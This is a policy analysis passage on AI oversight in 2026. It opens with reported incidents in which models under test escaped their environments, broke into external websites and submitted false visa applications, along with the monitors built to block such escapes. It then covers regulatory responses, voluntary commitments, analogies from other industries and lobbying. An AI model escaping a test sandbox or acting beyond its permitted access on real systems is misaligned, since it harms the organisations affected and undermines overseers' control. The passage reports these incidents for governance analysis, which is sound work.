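Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before it takes effect. It asked outside testers to confirm that each environment was sealed, state clearly which targets were off limits, and watch tests as they ran. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks.

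These measures dealt mainly with hacking tests and training. Nineteen of the visa applications date from August, when the company was putting the measures in place, so the problem extended beyond what these first measures covered. After finding the website incidents, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Tests by the UK government's AISI also led to unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the institute was building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An overseer that runs its own tests can therefore cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, and it should have to report such accidents too.

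### The White House demand for incident reports

Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, the day it published its report on the website incidents. The task force responded with a public statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It said this "notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation".

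The statement sounds like a regulation, but it cites no statute, does not define an incident, gives no deadline more precise than "immediately" and names no penalty. Curi and colleagues also noted that it left enforcement unclear. The task force referred to the memorandum of understanding that Trump had secured with the companies, apparently meaning the accord. But the accord does not state a duty to report incidents to the government, so the demand went further than what the companies had signed.

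The statement is therefore probably not legally binding, but a company would still be unwise to ignore it. The Commerce Department had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June, and two of the task force's leaders hold senior posts at the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission. A developer that hid an incident could expect trouble from at least one of these agencies. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the officials issued a warning backed by real sanctions, but did not say which sanction would follow which failure. That vagueness makes the warning harder to rely on, both for companies and for the people an incident might harm.

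Anthropic and the task force also disagreed about how serious the incidents were. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described their real-world impact as minimal and ranked them well below the earlier break-ins. The task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions have some merit. Nobody appears to have suffered much harm, but a government cannot easily dismiss false visa applications, whether a person or an AI submits them.

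The task force did not exist until October, so it could not have responded to the worse incidents in July. The timing of officials' objections is therefore weak evidence that they objected loudly only when their own websites were affected.

A sensible reporting rule would also have to separate disclosure to the affected organisations from disclosure to the public. The task force's statement combined them, asking for "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic had withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An affected hospital should hear about a break-in at once, but telling the public before the hospital has fixed the flaw could help other attackers.

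### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC had started investigating in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, a day after the companies signed the accord. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the agency's confirmation.

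In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Axios. Axios's source said the commission would later send demands to third-party AI organisations and planned to compel executives to testify. Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

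In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Companies under investigation usually promise to cooperate, so this statement is weak evidence of OpenAI's goals. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Unlike the task force's statement, these demands are ones the commission can ask a court to enforce. The companies received them 85 days after OpenAI's announcement in July. Officials no longer have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. They could find out, for example, who at OpenAI knew about the agents' internet access in May, and whether anyone objected when the tests resumed in July.

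The commission's powers, however, are poorly suited to these incidents. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, but the break-in at Hugging Face is not a typical consumer harm, and the visa applications apparently harmed no customers. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission could more easily argue that a company told customers its models were safer than its own records showed. As with a broken promise under the accord, such a case would punish the company only for the false statement, not for its weak precautions.

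The investigation may also make companies less candid. As a leader of the task force, Ferguson is asking developers to report their failures immediately and in full, while his commission gathers evidence that it could use against them. Companies' lawyers may therefore advise them to disclose less. The risk is worth taking if nobody could otherwise compel companies to answer, but it is a reason to judge them partly on how complete their reports are, and to treat those that hide an incident much more harshly than those that report one.

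### Was this what partners do?

Defenders of the partnership can point to a fairly good record. Both companies disclosed serious failures within days of understanding them, brought in outside reviewers and slowed some of their work. Anthropic checked its records because a competitor had been open about a problem, which is how a safety culture should spread. The companies also described their models as reckless, which companies with something to hide would not normally do.

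Sceptics can answer that most of the delay came before the companies understood what had happened, and that the companies were partly to blame for it. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that went wrong. Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the fact. Legal pressure may also have encouraged the companies to be open, since some states impose their own reporting duties and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

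The evidence supports the defenders' view that companies are open about the incidents they find, but also the sceptics' view that companies don't look hard enough for them. The second problem may matter more for oversight, because a duty to report incidents does nothing about those a company has never looked for, and can even discourage it from looking.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that searching its old test records would uncover a break-in, and that reporting one would cost it $100 million. If it does not search, there is a 10% chance that an existing break-in comes to light anyway, at a cost of $300 million. The expected cost is $50 million if it searches and $15 million (50% × 10% × $300 million) if it does not. A company that cared only about money would therefore not search unless the $300 million cost rose above $1 billion or the government required the search.

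On these invented figures, Anthropic's review went against its narrow financial interest, which counts in its favour. The October demand did not give less conscientious companies a reason to conduct a similar review. Officials told companies to report incidents quickly, but did not tell them to monitor their tests or keep the records that would reveal incidents.

The record on the July incidents only partly passes the consequence test. The incidents had significant consequences for both companies, but the companies chose most of those consequences themselves. OpenAI, for example, decided which training to pause and for how long. The commission's demands were the first clear legal consequence. They require the companies to hand over evidence, but not to repair a model or halt a test. Forcing a company to do either would take a successful case or a settlement, and the commission generally cannot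 fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The demands rest on a general consumer-protection law that Congress passed long before frontier models existed.

The durability test gives a weaker result. Anthropic says it is establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, and OpenAI has promised to keep sharing what it learns, but either could stop after a change of leadership or a bad quarter. The task force could drop its demand as easily as it issued it. A company cannot withdraw from the commission's investigation, so the investigation would continue even if the company and the government quarrelled. It might end if the commission changed its mind, and the commission's chairman also sits on a task force that answers to the president.

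## Whether voluntary commitments are kept, in AI and in other industries

It is too early to judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic will keep the promises they made after the July incidents. But both companies, and many others, also made promises at the White House in 2023, and researchers have had time to check those. Chemical companies, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have policed themselves for much longer, with very different results.

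### What the companies promised in 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. President Biden said they had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

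1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark audio and images as AI-generated;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
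8. support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, so a developer slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that the commitments never covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the developer's own best.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump left the commitments in place, but neither administration set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

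### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

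Anthropic's result shows how the scoring worked:

| Commitment | Points | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | It described internal and external tests covering the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | It gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | It did not specifically say that it limited access to the weights to staff who needed it |
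| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | It ran a programme that paid outsiders for finding safety flaws |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | It made no audio or image models, so it got these points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | It published capabilities, limitations and test results |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | The researchers found no evidence on privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
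| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | The researchers found no qualifying work |
| **Total** | **24 of 30 (80%)** | |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. It earned one of those 20 points, for protecting children, by reporting child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. American law already requires online services to report such material they know of, so that point is not evidence that the White House promise changed anything.

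The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws.

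All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise their models' abilities, as Wang and colleagues noted, so they would probably have done that without the commitment. Publishing safety evaluations is a better test of whether they kept it, and 11 of the 16 failed that test.

The companies also have a poor record of sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, for their 2024 testing agreements. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only nonpublic information. Google and Microsoft made the promise in July 2023, but CAISI did not announce testing agreements with either until May 2026. They may have shared information privately before then. If not, they took almost three years to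 do what OpenAI and Anthropic had done in one.

A company could score low without breaking its commitments, because only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything. A developer that guarded its weights perfectly but never described how would have scored zero on security, and it might have had good reasons for not publishing. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. The scores could therefore understate or overstate what companies actually did. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

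Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had fulfilled them, and that companies publicly report their progress, for example after six months. The accord's December deadlines partly meet the first recommendation, but its auditors will report to the companies' own boards.

### Promises that companies rewrote

The most recent broad audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July, shortly before OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins became public. An independent panel graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the grades for the five American developers.

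| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |

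Reviewers rated the three leading companies highest on information sharing and lowest on existential safety, which concerns how well prepared the companies are to control far more capable systems.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. An ordinary compliance audit could miss this. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that adds more than a 0.5% risk of disaster. Its next model adds 1%, so it raises the limit to 2% and releases the model. An auditor who checked the release against the current policy would report full compliance. To catch the change, the auditor would have to compare each version of the policy with the previous one.

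Some policy changes are reasonable, since a company may learn that a limit was badly designed. But a voluntary promise gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes expensive. Under the durability test, this is a more serious problem than a low disclosure score.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is not neutral. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and poor grades support its case. Its largest known donor, Vitalik Buterin, is a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, not an AI developer. The letter grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment, so small differences between companies don't mean much. The weakened pledges are stronger evidence because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

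### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

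*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had worked. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which manufacturing plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. Programme membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

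The researchers had to make very different plants comparable, which they did in three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that companies had to report. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of something relatively harmless, such as isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each line of business and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release.
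3. They measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate, then averaged the results across each company's plants.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They may have joined because membership gave their reputations some protection, or because they had the most to learn.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. Allowing for differences such as size, non-members' yearly rate of reducing toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than two. This gap persisted when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. When they instead compared plants with others in the same line of business, members again improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant with the same controls.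 King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly in 1990 or had already made the easiest improvements. The programme may also have had benefits that could not be seen in the data, such as making accidents less likely or drawing public attention to polluters outside it. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an executive could truthfully have cited the fall as progress under Responsible Care, even though non-members improved faster.

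The paper blamed the lack of sanctions. The association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law may be part of the reason sanctions were lacking, because it often restricts how competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

The industry later tightened Responsible Care, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued that successful self-regulation uses pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and impartial third parties to check on them. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,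 he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to improve.

Like the AI commitments, Responsible Care required companies to follow procedures but let each company decide how much safety those procedures should produce. King and Lenox could still measure the program's results because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. No law requires AI developers to report a comparable measure of risk, so the same study would be impossible in AI.

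### Which firms keep a promise to police themselves

Some companies keep their voluntary commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings can both be true because a manager who volunteers without a threat is more likely to believe in the idea, and regular inspections make it harder for colleagues to neglect it when money is short. A manager who volunteers under threat may mainly want the regulator to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly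 less likely to keep their commitments.

Companies in the study chose whether to make a commitment, so the effect of the commitment cannot be fully separated from existing differences between companies that made one and those that did not. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

Their findings complicate the claim in responsive regulation theory that a background threat makes cooperation work. If AI companies behave like these facilities, an agreement made under pressure, such as OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6, is less likely to last. The companies signed the accord under little explicit threat, but its weakness is that it created no government surveillance.

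The finding about poor compliers also matters for the accord, whose weakest signatories may need outside enforcement the most. The index's failing grade for xAI gives some reason not to rely on that company's promises alone, although the grade is not a record of legal violations.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded later that year by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every 24 months, across 66 sites and 26 utilities, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

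INPO's inspectors include experienced staff from other plants. Companies help develop its standards, but INPO makes the final decision. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes what happens when a plant does badly. INPO follows up formally and can take the problem to the company's board, which has sometimes led to changes in senior management. A poor rating also affects the cost and amount of the company's insurance cover. Pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown.

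Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority and demanded more accountability.

In the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success, based on well over 100 interviews and other research. This method explains how inspectors and managers behaved, but it is weaker than King and Lenox's at showing cause and effect, because there was no group of American reactors outside INPO to compare with its members, and the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also changed after the accident. INPO was also fallible. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

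Still, INPO had stronger ways to influence its members than the chemical association did. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Executives therefore knew they could lose the right to operate if they ignored their peers. Their companies also sold only in regional markets where competition was regulated, so they lost less by taking time over safety.

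Each company also had a financial interest in the safety of the others, because federal law makes nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident at any plant. The blogger Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, argues that this shared liability prompted the industry to create INPO, and that it would be nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without belonging. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill put more weight on reputation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

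INPO keeps its reports confidential, so it fails the disclosure test. It has been able to work in private because insurers, company boards and the NRC can act on bad news. CAISI's unpublished findings do not have the same effect, because nobody outside the company can require the company to act on them.

### Boeing and its own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. These "authorised representatives" act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for about 18 months, using company documents, interviews and information from whistleblowers. It published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification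 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test result.

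Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to present the plane as little different from older models. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In an internal survey in 2016, while the FAA was certifying the plane, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found that some representatives knew about safety problems and did not pass them on, and that FAA managers in some cases overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

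The committee had good evidence from inside the company, but it studied only one failure in depth. The case shows that a regulator's power to refuse approval is of limited use if the people who would discover a problem depend on the company. But manufacturers' staff had helped to certify planes for decades while flying became much safer, so the case is not evidence that delegation always fails. In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for manufacturers to interfere with staff who do this work and gave the FAA more control over their appointment.

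Giving AI companies a regulator like the FAA would not be enough if their own staff still did most of the testing.

### What carries over to AI

| Arrangement | Who checked | What a bad result could cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company checked itself | Embarrassment. No expulsions | Members improved no faster than others |
| Nuclear peer inspection | Inspectors from INPO | Higher insurance costs, replacement of managers, or a shutdown | Much safer operation, according to Rees |
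| Certification of the 737 MAX | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Refusal of approval | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| AI commitments of 2023 | Nobody, until outside researchers did | No stated penalty | An average score of 53% on public evidence |

INPO combined independent inspection with real consequences. Responsible Care had neither in its early years, and the FAA could impose consequences but relied too much on inspectors who worked for Boeing. These cases are consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that companies are more likely to keep their promises when a regulator is watching. But four cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since nuclear plants also faced less competition.

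In some ways the AI industry is well placed to copy INPO. Six companies signed the accord, far fewer than the 26 utilities that INPO inspected, so each can easily see who is failing to cooperate. Developers know more about their models than the government does, just as nuclear operators know more about their plants. They also share a reputation, so if one company's model caused a disaster, customers and legislators would probably become warier of the others.

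Competition is the biggest difference. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, explained in a 2015 presentation that other industries might struggle to copy it because utilities mostly served separate regions, used essentially identical technology and had no secrets to protect from one another. A nuclear engineer could inspect another company's reactor without learning anything that would take away its customers, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected an unreleased Anthropic model might learn a lot and would also have a reason to recommend delaying its release.

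Making rivals share liability would help only partly. Suppose a law made each of five rivals pay $5 billion if the developer in the release example caused its $100 billion disaster. At a 1% risk, the launch would cost the rivals an expected $250 million in total, which would give them a strong reason to pay for inspectors. But the developer's incentives would not change unless those inspectors could penalise it or stop the launch. If the rivals' payments reduced the amount the developer owed, it would have even less reason to wait.

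Unlike nuclear plants and aircraft makers, AI developers also don't need the government's permission to operate. An AI version of INPO could report a dangerous model to CAISI, but CAISI has no power to act on the report. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, would be hard to apply to every safety failure.

Independent inspectors would be easier to arrange than a licensing system. Developers could all pay into a common fund that hires evaluators and assigns them to companies, so no evaluator would depend on pleasing one client. The evaluators could rate every company on the same scale without revealing trade secrets, and insurers and government buyers could use the ratings. This would be weaker than INPO backed by the NRC, but stronger than the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

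The chemical and nuclear industries acted only after disasters, and Congress tightened the rules for Boeing's inspectors only after two crashes. Waiting for an accident would be riskier with AI, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

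## Lobbying, political spending and what insiders say

AI developers can ask legislators for binding rules now, without waiting for a disaster, and several say they want such rules. Their detailed requests, along with their and their investors' political spending, give a better idea of how strict they want those rules to be.

### What the companies ask for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the June order. The two documents differed only slightly, chiefly over who should test the most capable models, according to *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026). The order gave the NSA the central role, while OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do the testing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would try to change Trump's mind. He also thought the planned benchmark left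 unclear how much scrutiny the NSA would give a model.

Altman nevertheless said the order "gets the balance right". The disagreement is more informative than the praise, since OpenAI's next model was about to go before the same administration and the company had every reason to be polite. But OpenAI may have had mixed motives for preferring CAISI. Lehane praised its "sophisticated testing" and said OpenAI and Anthropic had developed a close relationship with it. Testers who know a company well may find more problems, but they may also be easier for the company to deal with than an intelligence agency.

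In July, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position more fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He called for federal testing led by CAISI and for "clear requirements" on companies developing the most capable systems, including independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and protection for whistleblowers. The accord, which OpenAI signed in September, made none of this compulsory.

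Unlike Amodei, however, Lehane did not ask for an agency that could block a release. His proposals would give testers better access and make the rules more durable, but they state no penalty for a developer that launches a model despite an alarming result. He also wanted policy to concentrate on "preventing harm before it occurs", instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. This is a good argument for testing, but it would be a poor reason to weaken companies' legal liability, because testers who can't stop a launch do not replace a court that can make the company pay for the damage. Lehane does not take a position in the post on who should pay.

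Google and Meta have committed to less. Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. Meta signed the accord and lobbies on AI transparency, but neither shows what legal requirements it would accept.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Lehane credits California with establishing the core disclosure rules and New York with showing that another state could adopt them. Illinois, the most recent of the three, added independent verification of key disclosures. The table compares the elements he considers essential with the terms of the accord.

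| Subject | State laws, in OpenAI's description | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers document a safety framework and publish their assessments and results | Companies monitor risks internally, with no stated duty to publish |
| Serious incidents | Developers report them | No stated duty to report them to the government |
| Audits | Independent verification of key disclosures, in Illinois | An external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |

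This description comes from an interested party. Lehane wrote that such laws often include other provisions to win enough votes to pass, and he would like other states to copy only the essential provisions. None of the elements he lists would let an official stop a model's release.

Even so, OpenAI supports requirements for published assessments and incident reports in three large states, so the cost of producing them is unlikely to explain why the accord left them out. The White House could probably have asked for more. Compulsory disclosure would also close a gap left by the 2023 commitments, under which most companies published no safety evaluations.

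Lehane called his strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. This also differs from the White House's position, because Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb states' ability to regulate AI, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The July post does not call for Congress to override state law (pre-emption), and it accepts that state laws will not all be identical.

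But matching state laws can limit what states do as well as spread good rules. Lehane warned against "policy creep" and wanted states to stay out of highly technical reviews and major national security risks. A state that wanted to require testing before release would break the pattern. If states kept to the pattern and Congress failed to act, neither would require that testing.

### Lobbying

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. These figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and, for Nvidia, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

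| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The older companies spend more on lobbying, but the AI specialists' spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI spent a record $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and more in the second. Meta's spending barely changed over the year, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

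*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a nonprofit that investigates government, found that combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia continued to grow in the third quarter, rising 23% from the second to about $7.5 million. POGO's method produces higher totals than the figures in the table, so the growth rate is more useful here than the amount.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

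These figures are limited evidence of the companies' goals. The disclosures list subjects, such as "AI safety standards" in Anthropic's case, but a company can lobby to strengthen safety standards or to weaken them. Large companies also lobby on many other issues, and Meta's subjects in the second quarter included child safety, privacy and energy. The June export controls gave Anthropic a defensive reason to spend more that quarter.

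The amount also doesn't show how much a company cares, because lobbying costs little compared with what is at stake. OpenAI's $1.2 million is 0.3% of the $400 million that the developer in the release example gained by launching early. Spending that much would pay off if it raised the chance of being allowed such a launch by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### Two rival political networks

Developers and their backers have put far more money into elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, often support opposite sides.

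Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, part of the second network, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is over 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, and four times CAISI's annual appropriation. Sledge (2026) tracked both networks for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary of the findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI.

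The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. He had written an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly and was running for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan. Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting him, while Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost in June. In July, Lehane praised New York's frontier law.

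This is the clearest mismatch between what people connected with OpenAI say and what they fund, although there are innocent explanations. An executive or investor can spend private money without the company's agreement. OpenAI might also accept New York's final law and still oppose the legislator's wider plans. But if OpenAI wants states to write frontier laws, a network that punishes a legislator for trying works against that goal.

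Developers do not have a single legislative goal that the government could share. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million is a counterexample, and POGO itself noted that some companies favour more oversight.

Few of the candidates this money supported won close races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But White (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reporting that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million and that most of their spending in competitive races supported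 losing candidates.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The rest could still have been useful to the donors, since a member of Congress who would have won anyway may remember who helped. The spending on Bores may also have discouraged other legislators from proposing similar bills, though that effect would be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never written. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

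By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the donations show that the industry tried to influence policy, but the election results are weak evidence that it succeeded. Outsiders may also have trouble identifying donors, which would prevent them from comparing the donors' public statements with their spending. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules.

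### Conviction or advantage?

Anthropic's support for regulation has also attracted suspicion. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) argued in an opinion column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, that big business does not need to capture AI regulation because it created the rules in the first place.

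A company might make the same donations whether it wanted to keep newcomers out or feared a catastrophe, so the content of its proposals is better evidence of its motive. A company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out would favour rules that bound every developer, including small ones, while one worried about catastrophe would accept rules that bound only the developers of the most capable models, even if smaller rivals gained an advantage. Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which fits concern about catastrophe better. It might still gain if its safety work were further along than its rivals', because complying would then cost it less.

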